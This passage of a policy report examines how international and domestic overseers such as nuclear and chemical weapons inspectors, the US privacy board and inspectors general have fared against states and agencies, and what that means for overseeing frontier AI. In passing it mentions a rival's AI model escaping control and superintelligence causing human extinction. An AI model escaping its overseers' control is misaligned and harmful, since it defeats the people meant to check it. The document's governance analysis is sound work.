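The auditors in these experiments could not punish anyone themselves. They depended on a regulator that could close a factory, on voters, or on prosecutors and judges. The experiments did not randomize punishment, so the evidence that it matters is indirect. Still, the dirtiest factories and the village heads closest to an election, who had the most to lose, responded most. The Gujarat results suggest that letting AI companies choose their own auditors is risky, even if the auditors are well qualified and bound by strict rules.

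Rechecks would be harder to design for AI. Two laboratories that sample the same waste water should get similar results, but two teams that test a model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one is better at finding them. A second team could check whether a company ran a test, which version it used and whether the report matches the records, but it would have more difficulty establishing whether the model is safe. A bonus for matching the recheck might also discourage auditors from trying unusual tests that could find something new.

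Theft and pollution are also common enough for researchers to measure a moderate change within a year or two, but the worst AI accidents may be so rare that good and bad auditing produce the same record for a decade. An experiment needs many participants, too. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, so a lottery would keep assigning the same few auditors to the same companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit frontier AI, but they would give the company more time to befriend the auditor.

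The organisations in these experiments were weak compared with an army or a large AI company. The Gujarat factories had each invested less than about $2 million, and an average Indonesian village had a yearly budget of $7,800. The Brazilian lottery covered only municipalities with up to 500,000 inhabitants. In each case, the auditors also had the support of a government with authority over those they audited, whereas a national defence ministry has no higher government above it. Gujarat's regulator, for example, had cut off the electricity or other utilities of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial.

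## Case histories of international inspectors facing states

Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but international inspectors have no comparable power over a state. They enter under a treaty or a United Nations resolution. If the state refuses them, they can only report the refusal to other governments, which decide whether to act. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have worked under these conditions for decades, and an international AI body would probably have to as well.

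### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and accept the agency's inspections. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check that none is missing. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's 35-country board can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes this.

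Iraq passed these inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors came to the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year and counted the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The inspectors did not go into those buildings, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and of lifting the oil embargo. Inspectors could now go anywhere, and they had satellite photographs and a defector's account to guide them. In June 1991 they followed a convoy of trucks leaving a military site near Fallujah. Soldiers fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed the load, which included parts of large magnets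 for enriching uranium. Iraq admitted the enrichment work the next month. In September the inspectors found papers on weapons design in Baghdad. Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days, until the Security Council pressured Iraq into letting them leave with the documents.

Wider access, foreign intelligence and the threat of force all came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An AI agency is unlikely to start with a defeated country that must accept whatever inspectors ask for. But the failure before 1991 shows that an AI body allowed to examine only the models and data centres a government declares could give that government a clean record while the important work goes on next door.

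### The inspection North Korea refused

The IAEA already had a power that might have helped in Iraq, the "special inspection", which lets it demand access to further locations if it considers a state's information inadequate. In February 1992 its board confirmed that this power covered undeclared sites.

North Korea gave the agency a reason to use it within a year. The country had declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Inspectors took dust samples, and the laboratory results pointed to several batches, so North Korea could have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like waste stores, and the waste would have helped to establish how much plutonium the country had made. In February 1993 the agency's director-general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both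 sites. The board looked at the photographs and gave North Korea a month to agree.

North Korea replied that the sites were military and announced that it would leave the treaty. The board reported it to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions and had a veto. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but did not penalise it.

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under an agreement signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production while IAEA inspectors watched, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal postponed the inspection of the waste sites, and that inspection never took place. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty, and in 2006 tested a nuclear bomb.

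The demand partly succeeded, because the inspectors had exposed a false declaration and North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years. But the halt required American fuel oil and reactors, and North Korea kept the two sites closed throughout. For at least the next thirty years the IAEA did not demand a special inspection from any other unwilling state, not even Syria, where Israel bombed a building in 2007 that the agency later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Another refusal without consequences would have further weakened the agency's power to demand such inspections.

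In 1997 the agency's board instead approved the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. The state then declares much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. These visits can be routine, whereas a special inspection amounts to an accusation. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline.

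### Iran since 2025

Iran has twice begun applying the Additional Protocol and later stopped. It signed in 2003, after an opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant, and stopped applying the protocol in 2006, when the board reported Iran to the Security Council. It resumed in 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions, then stopped again in 2021, after the United States left the deal and reimposed sanctions. In both periods Iran treated access as something to exchange for better terms.

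On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Russia and China voted against the resolution. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that, in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

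The agency therefore doesn't know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. They were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. The agency says it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. It is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

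The inspectors have plenty of diplomatic support. The United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the November meeting. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a month earlier the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. But Iran has already suffered much of what its opponents could threaten. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and a second American and Israeli campaign, begun in February 2026, killed Iran's supreme leader. Further pressure may add little unless Iran's opponents also offer something in return.

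Iran argues that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to bomb the same sites again. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, complained of blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The Associated Press reported that Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep its findings confidential. These complaints suit a government that may want to hide its uranium, but they are not absurd. An inspector's report on which buildings survived would help anyone planning another air strike, and two of the governments that want Iran to be transparent have already bombed it.

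### United Nations inspectors in Iraq and the charge of spying

The Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq far stronger powers than the IAEA normally has. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. A resolution of August 1991 required Iraq to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle they wanted to see. The inspectors had helicopters and the use of an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq could not freely export oil until they certified that it had disarmed.

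Although Iraq obstructed the weapons inspectors, they supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. They also traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors' position weakened as the UN Security Council divided. By the late 1990s, Russia, France and China wanted to ease the sanctions, and Iraq had less reason to fear a united response.

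The commission depended on governments for specialists and intelligence. Iraqi security units were moving documents ahead of the inspectors, so the inspectors began to intercept the units' radio traffic with foreign help. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the commission's remote monitoring equipment for almost three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling the commission. American officials maintained that intelligence work in Iraq had supported the inspections.

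By then the inspectors had already withdrawn, in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the targets were security organisations that the inspectors had investigated. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse to keep them out, and the newspaper reports showed that the accusation was partly true. The Security Council replaced the commission with a new one, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than for the governments that had sent them.

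UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was preparing to invade. It carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no active weapons programme. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear work. Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, asked for several more months. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their own search teams later confirmed that Iraq no longer had stockpiles of banned weapons. The threat of invasion had probably led Iraq to admit the inspectors, but the governments making the threat did not treat the inspectors' findings as binding.

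An AI agency would have the same trouble with intelligence. It could not find a secret data centre without satellite images, customs records or informants, and the governments with the best intelligence are also the leading competitors in AI. Employing its own staff, as UNMOVIC did, would help. So would a rule that the agency may receive information from governments but may not share anything about a company's models with them, although the Iraqi case suggests that such a rule is hard to enforce on an intelligence agency.

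### The chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a treaty that took effect in 1997. In 2000 its member states unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a year before his term was due to end. In 2002 the United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its contribution. That April a special conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

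Bustani believed that the United States wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, and OPCW inspections there would have made a war harder to justify. American officials denied this and stood by their criticism of his management. Whatever the motive, one large contributor had removed the head of an independent organisation in the middle of his term.

An international labour tribunal ruled in July 2003 that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that officials would be open to political pressure if member states could dismiss them at will. Bustani won compensation, but the organisation had appointed his successor a year earlier. To protect the director of an AI agency, a treaty would have to let a tribunal suspend a dismissal until it had judged the reasons, much as American courts have kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. It would also help if no country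 paid as much as a fifth of the budget, or if members had to pay several years in advance.

The chemical weapons treaty also gives its members an unusually strong power, the right to request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The other state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in some other way.

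No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States and others have accused several members of cheating. The reasons are probably political. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the other state cleared the site in time, the inspection embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. The suspect may also retaliate with a request of its own. The treaty bans states from refusing an inspection, but the American law that implements it lets the president refuse one that may threaten national security.

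The organisation's routine work has gone better. By 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapon stockpile that members had declared. They also regularly visit private chemical plants, so commercial secrecy does not rule out international inspection. But as in Iraq before 1991, the system is much better at checking declared material than at finding what a state has hidden. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but the organisation's own investigators later concluded that it had used chemical weapons again.

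### An agency that controls access to chips

Proposals for an international AI body differ mainly in what they would do about a state that refuses to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most developed answer. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

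National institutes would first test models and agree on methods, and the agency would compare companies' published promises with their conduct. Remote checks would come next. For example, a monitor could send a coded challenge to a chip and time the reply, which would arrive slightly late if the chip had been smuggled to another continent. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the last stage. They might examine a few randomly chosen chips for tampering without seeing what the chips were computing, which would partly address fears of spying.

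The penalty is better designed than the one North Korea faced, because it does not need a Security Council vote. Advanced chips, unlike enriched uranium, go out of date within a few years, so a country that leaves the agreement cannot rely on its stockpile for long. Belfield argues that control is feasible because many steps in making the chips each depend on one to three companies in a handful of allied countries.

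The threat would work best against countries that import their chips, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. It would work badly against the United States, which designs most of them. If the American government shut out the agency's inspectors, Taiwan or the Netherlands would have to withhold chips or chip-making machines from the ally that protects them. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, at least at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. The two countries where companies do most frontier development could therefore refuse inspections with little immediate consequence.

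Belfield's timetable is also slow. The IAEA agreed its standard terms for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. AI has developed faster. According to Belfield, OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computing to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-2, which was only four years older.

### A treaty between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that starts with the two countries Belfield's penalty can hardly reach. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think building it with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and want to postpone it, possibly for decades.

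The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council. The treaty sets its limits in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

| Computing used for a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | no approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | approval in advance and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | prohibited |

If Belfield's estimate is right, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twenty times the maximum the treaty would allow. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. To find hidden chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, satellite and other intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

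A smaller country that refused would face sanctions, visa bans and a loss of chip imports. If these failed, the coalition might disrupt its project by anything from sabotage to air strikes. The bombing of Iran is a discouraging precedent, because it wrecked the known enrichment plants but also made inspectors lose track of the uranium. Similarly, an attack on a data centre would destroy the chips, but a copy of the model might survive elsewhere.

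If China or the United States refused, no higher authority could enforce the treaty. Each would have to rely on the other's fear that the race would start again. Scher and colleagues therefore support separate verification by each government, so that neither has to trust a shared inspectorate. Belfield mentions a precedent from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union for many years would not accept inspectors on its territory. The arms-control agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites and other intelligence that each side gathered for itself. Satellites can detect a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but they can't show what it is used for, so AI inspectors would eventually have to go inside.

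The challenge inspections could also go unused, as they have under the chemical weapons treaty. One remedy would be to require each side to carry out a fixed number every year at sites it chooses. Requesting an inspection would then no longer imply an accusation, and finding nothing would embarrass nobody. Brazil's audit lottery avoids the same problem by picking towns at random.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They also list its drawbacks: the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and verification might leak sensitive information.

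### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Manchester Compact

Governments have proposed much less. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and call states together when models reach certain levels of capability. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

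The United States and China stayed out (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). A country that ignores the appeal faces no penalty, since its signatories have promised only to explore creating an institution. If they built one without the two leading countries, it could examine models that companies want to sell in its members' markets, but it could not enter an American or Chinese training facility. The members would have some leverage, because the European Union can already restrict a model's sale and the Netherlands, another signatory, is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Using either form of leverage against the United States would risk retaliation in trade and defence, which is a lot to ask of governments that have so far agreed only on a one-page text.

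Britain wants an agreement that includes the major powers. At the Security Council in September, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to seek a single set of global standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since named the plan the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants such international principles before a British AI bill.

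The plan's main attraction is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the group decides by consensus and has no inspectors or permanent staff. Either government could block a sentence in the draft, leaving the others to choose between a weaker text and none. A country that signed and then ignored the compact would face criticism at the next summit. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies made similar promises in Paris on 9 November, when they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings of serious incidents.

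Weak oversight can grow stronger over time. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and most countries now accept intrusive inspections. A duty to report incidents could likewise give a later agency its first evidence. The compact would be more useful for this purpose if it fixed a date for negotiating inspections, because the IAEA's members widened its powers only after Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme was discovered.

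### Why the US government objects

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution and that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. He also cited competition with China, saying the United States was leading "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

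His officials have made the case more diplomatically. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify a pause or a new global governance structure, and invited allies to share the benefits of American technology, ABC News reported. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had urged governments to approach AI through the "lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

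Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was regularly inspected. An American government could reasonably fear that its own press and courts would hold it to an AI treaty while a more secretive rival cheated. Inspections in Iraq were also used for spying, so it could fear that foreign inspectors in American data centres might steal the technology.

These are reasons to insist on good verification. The objection to a pause does not apply to every proposal, since the Finnish-Norwegian call is for tests and reporting and does not mention a halt. The American lead may also be too short to rely on. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. And a lead alone would not protect a country if a rival's model escaped control or helped terrorists.

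The American companies that would have to admit the inspectors are more willing than their government, but only the government can sign a treaty. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for international standards and fast reporting of incidents, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do. In May OpenAI supported a global body under American leadership with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Hallas (2026) points out in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the body sought in the Finnish-Norwegian call resembles one Anthropic has proposed. The companies risk little by offering such support while the government is certain to refuse, and their attitude to inspectors is untested.

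China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology clubs and "digital hegemony", which suggests that China would resist an agency of American allies like Belfield's. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it could also veto any penalty against itself. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September even as Trump rejected guardrails in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). North Korea's freeze came from direct talks with the United States after the Security Council had failed to act, so a bilateral deal may be a more likely route to inspections than a UN agency.

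### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors have a standard for how much material matters. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contain about 265 kilograms of that isotope, enough for ten bombs. Because of this standard, inspectors don't need to argue about what Iran could do with the uranium, even if they argue about whether Iran has it.

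AI has no such unit. The proposals count computing instead, because an inspector can measure it before a model exists, whereas a model's dangerous abilities may become apparent only after training. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than GPT-4 used. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each change would need the agreement of governments whose companies it would hurt. Belfield accepts that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

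If someone steals uranium, the next inspection can reveal that some is missing, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, and the copy fits on a few disks. Fu urges countries to encourage developers to publish models for anyone to download, but no inspector can recall a model once it has been published. Belfield replies, correctly, that training a frontier model still takes an enormous and very visible plant. An agency could therefore hope to prevent the making of a dangerous model, but it could do little about one that already exists, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

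Private companies also lead in AI, whereas states ran the first nuclear programmes. This obstacle looks manageable, because chemical companies already accept OPCW inspectors and, by Belfield's count, only five to ten companies can afford frontier training. But companies can lobby their governments against a treaty before it exists. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft rules in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

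The nuclear system also exempts the strongest states from mandatory inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities they volunteer. These states could support strict inspections partly because the inspections applied to others. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect the countries that import frontier AI but not the United States and China, where companies develop most of it.

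## Case histories of overseers of armed forces and intelligence agencies

If the strongest states keep foreign inspectors out, only domestic bodies can check what their armed forces and intelligence agencies do with AI. Several democracies already have bodies that oversee surveillance, interrogation and weapons testing. The agencies rarely defy these overseers openly, and more often delay, classify the findings or respond with a rival review. Sometimes a president or minister leaves an overseer with too few people to function.

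### The US privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews American counterterrorism programmes. Congress created it in 2004 and at first let the president dismiss its members at will. The White House heavily edited the board's first report to Congress, and in 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

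The board can see any relevant record in the executive branch, including classified ones, and question officials. If an agency refuses, the board reports this to the agency's head, who must by law provide the material. Eleven Members of Congress (2025), in a court brief about the board, point out that it can see internal deliberations that the executive might withhold from Congress. To get documents from a private company, however, the board must ask the attorney general for a subpoena.

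The board can only advise, so an agency can continue a programme that the board recommends ending. The chair is its only full-time member. According to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, the board had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. That is about $70 for every million dollars of the estimated $175 billion that the United States spent on counterterrorism in 2018.

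### What the board's reports changed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The secret court that authorises surveillance had approved the programme. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the programme invaded privacy and had produced little useful intelligence, and recommended ending it. Congress ended it in 2015.

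The board deserves only part of the credit. Snowden had made the programme public, a commission appointed by President Obama had also criticised it, and a federal appeals court had ruled weeks before the vote that the law did not authorise it. But senators who wanted to end the programme repeatedly cited the board's finding that the programme had little value, which the board could reach only because it had seen the secret files.

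The board's influence is easier to see in a CIA case that began without a leak. It examined programmes that the CIA ran under an executive order on foreign surveillance. Two senators wrote in 2021 that the CIA had withheld the nature and full extent of its collection even from the Senate intelligence committee until the board delivered its report. The CIA then released parts of the board's work. The board's staff had recommended that CIA officers write down a reason whenever they search the data for an American. The CIA's director committed to this only after Senator Ron Wyden asked for it at a public hearing, and a year later the director testified that the agency had done it.

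The board had more mixed results with Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also picks up messages Americans send them. In 2023 the board's members made 26 recommendations, and the members of Congress write that almost half became part of the 2024 law that renewed the programme. The table the members of Congress provide lists only ten (38%), some of which were adopted only in part. One of the ten expanded the use of the data by letting officials search it when they vet visa applicants.

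Congress also left out the board chair's recommendation that the surveillance court review searches for Americans' communications. A warrant requirement for these searches, which would have restrained the agencies most, failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie.

An agency that loses in court can still gain the power it wanted if the legislature changes the law. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that the government could not make a certain type of company help with Section 702 surveillance. In the same 2024 law, Congress widened the definition of companies that must help to include almost any service provider with access to communications equipment. The Justice Department promised to use the wider definition only for the type of company in the court case, but that promise may not bind later administrations.

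One of the adopted recommendations requires the government to declassify the surveillance court's significant rulings within 180 days. The court renewed the programme in March 2026. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by late November the ruling was still secret and 72 days overdue, and that the privacy group EPIC had sued for its release. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct, but outsiders cannot judge that accusation without the ruling. Meanwhile Congress has to consider renewing Section 702 without a public version of the court's latest findings, so the delay could help the agencies even if it ends in full disclosure.

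### How three dismissals disabled the board

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed all three Democrats on the board. The day after the inauguration, a White House official emailed two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days. Trump had nominated both in 2018. The third was the chair, whose term was about to end. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

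The board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot issue reports or advice in its own name, request a subpoena or start a new project. The dismissals did not change the board's legal mandate or its power of access, but nobody could use either for new work.

Williams argued that the board was in a stronger position than during earlier gaps. Under an October 2024 policy, its staff can finish existing projects and publish the results as long as one member remains. The staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire. They concluded that the surveillance still had significant value and that recent reforms had improved compliance, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A writer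 at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, promptly cited the report as a strong case for renewing the law.

The staff may well be right, but under the policy they could not widen the project's scope, and the one remaining member could block publication. Nobody could add a dissent, which is a loss because Congress had adopted four of the seven recommendations that two members made separately in 2023. Readers of the 2026 report cannot tell whether the full membership would have reached the same conclusions.

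A president can get this result without dismissing anyone, by not nominating replacements when members leave early, as most have. In 2017, during an earlier shortage of members, the board's eight or so employees were preparing to work without a quorum, according to emails in The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

LeBlanc and Felten sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their dismissal illegal, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. He reasoned that if the president could dismiss members freely, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee. The White House replied that the Constitution lets the president remove people who exercise executive power. On 1 July an appeals court suspended Walton's ruling. The court explained in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy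 and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) that only very clear language in a statute can restrict the president's power of removal. In 2007 Congress had deleted the line saying that members served at the president's pleasure, but it had not added a requirement that he have cause to dismiss them.

The appeals court put the case on hold in October 2025 to await *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the government won in June 2026. The appeals court had still not decided the case on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged it to side with the dismissed members. Four days later, a panel of the court heard arguments about removals from two little-known boards, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports.

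A court victory for LeBlanc and Felten would now achieve little by itself. According to the court order reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could have stayed only until January 2026. Even if LeBlanc returned, he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum.

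### A similar board for secret AI

The proposal in Just Security from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, uses the privacy board as a model for overseeing AI in national security. Congress could expand the board or create a new body. Either would oversee all AI in national security systems, from the decision to build a system to its use, with access to training data, test results and the models themselves. Each agency would appoint a senior official to tell the overseer about existing and planned systems, and the overseer could recommend that an agency stop using one.

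Several of these proposals would fix weaknesses in the existing privacy board. Members would work full time, outside technical experts would advise them, and higher salaries would help the body recruit specialists. The duty to notify is especially useful because an overseer cannot request records of a system it does not know exists. The body would also have to request declassification of its reports. Critics of the privacy board, including one of its members, say it failed to do this for a review of an NSA search tool.

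But the proposal predates the dismissals. It keeps the six-year term without adding protection from removal, and includes no plan for a board without a quorum. A new law should state the permitted causes of dismissal, although after *Slaughter* the courts might reject even that. Congress could also let staff open projects and publish without a quorum, and let members stay until their successors arrive. These rules would reduce what a president gains from a dismissal, though they wouldn't prevent one.

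An AI oversight body would need the power to issue its own subpoenas and enforce them in court, because private companies build much of the military's AI and hold many of the records. If it had to ask the attorney general for a subpoena, the attorney general, a member of the president's cabinet, could refuse in order to protect a supplier the president favored.

### Inspectors general and weapons testers

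Inspectors general work inside US government departments, where they audit spending and investigate misconduct. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them by email, including the one at the Pentagon. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but the only reason given in the emails was changing priorities.

In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the president had broken the law by dismissing inspectors general without notifying Congress in advance, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. The president could have given the notice and dismissed them again a month later. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy* calls the dismissals retaliatory and proposes stronger protections that would not require the Supreme Court to change its position. A notice period gives Congress time to object, but it does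 not protect inspectors general if a president can skip it without consequences.

The offices themselves survived. In December 2025 the Pentagon's office, under an acting head, published a report that found Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of a planned strike through the messaging app Signal. So career staff can still investigate even a minister after their office loses its head. But the law allows the defense secretary to block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general if it involves operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters, as long as Congress is told. An inquiry into an AI targeting system would probably fall under this rule.

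Hegseth also weakened the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by cutting its staff. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapons programme normally cannot enter full production until the office has reported. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

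The services also test their own weapons, so some of the office's work may have been redundant. But AI needs more testing than most weapons, because a software update can change how a system behaves and the enemy may learn to deceive it. The office still has its legal duties, and with half the staff it can meet them only by testing fewer systems or testing each less thoroughly. The cut required no change in the law, and outsiders may not notice its effect until a system fails.

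### The CIA and the Senate's interrogation report

The Senate intelligence committee has advantages that the privacy board lacks. The president cannot dismiss its members, and it helps decide the CIA's budget. In March 2009 it began to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 2001. It took five years and nine months to publish a summary.

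The CIA agreed to provide more than six million pages, but only on computers in a building it controlled. It hired contractors to read every document before the committee's staff could see it, which added to the delay. In 2010, more than 900 documents or pages that the staff already had access to disappeared from the system. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, later said the CIA had removed them.

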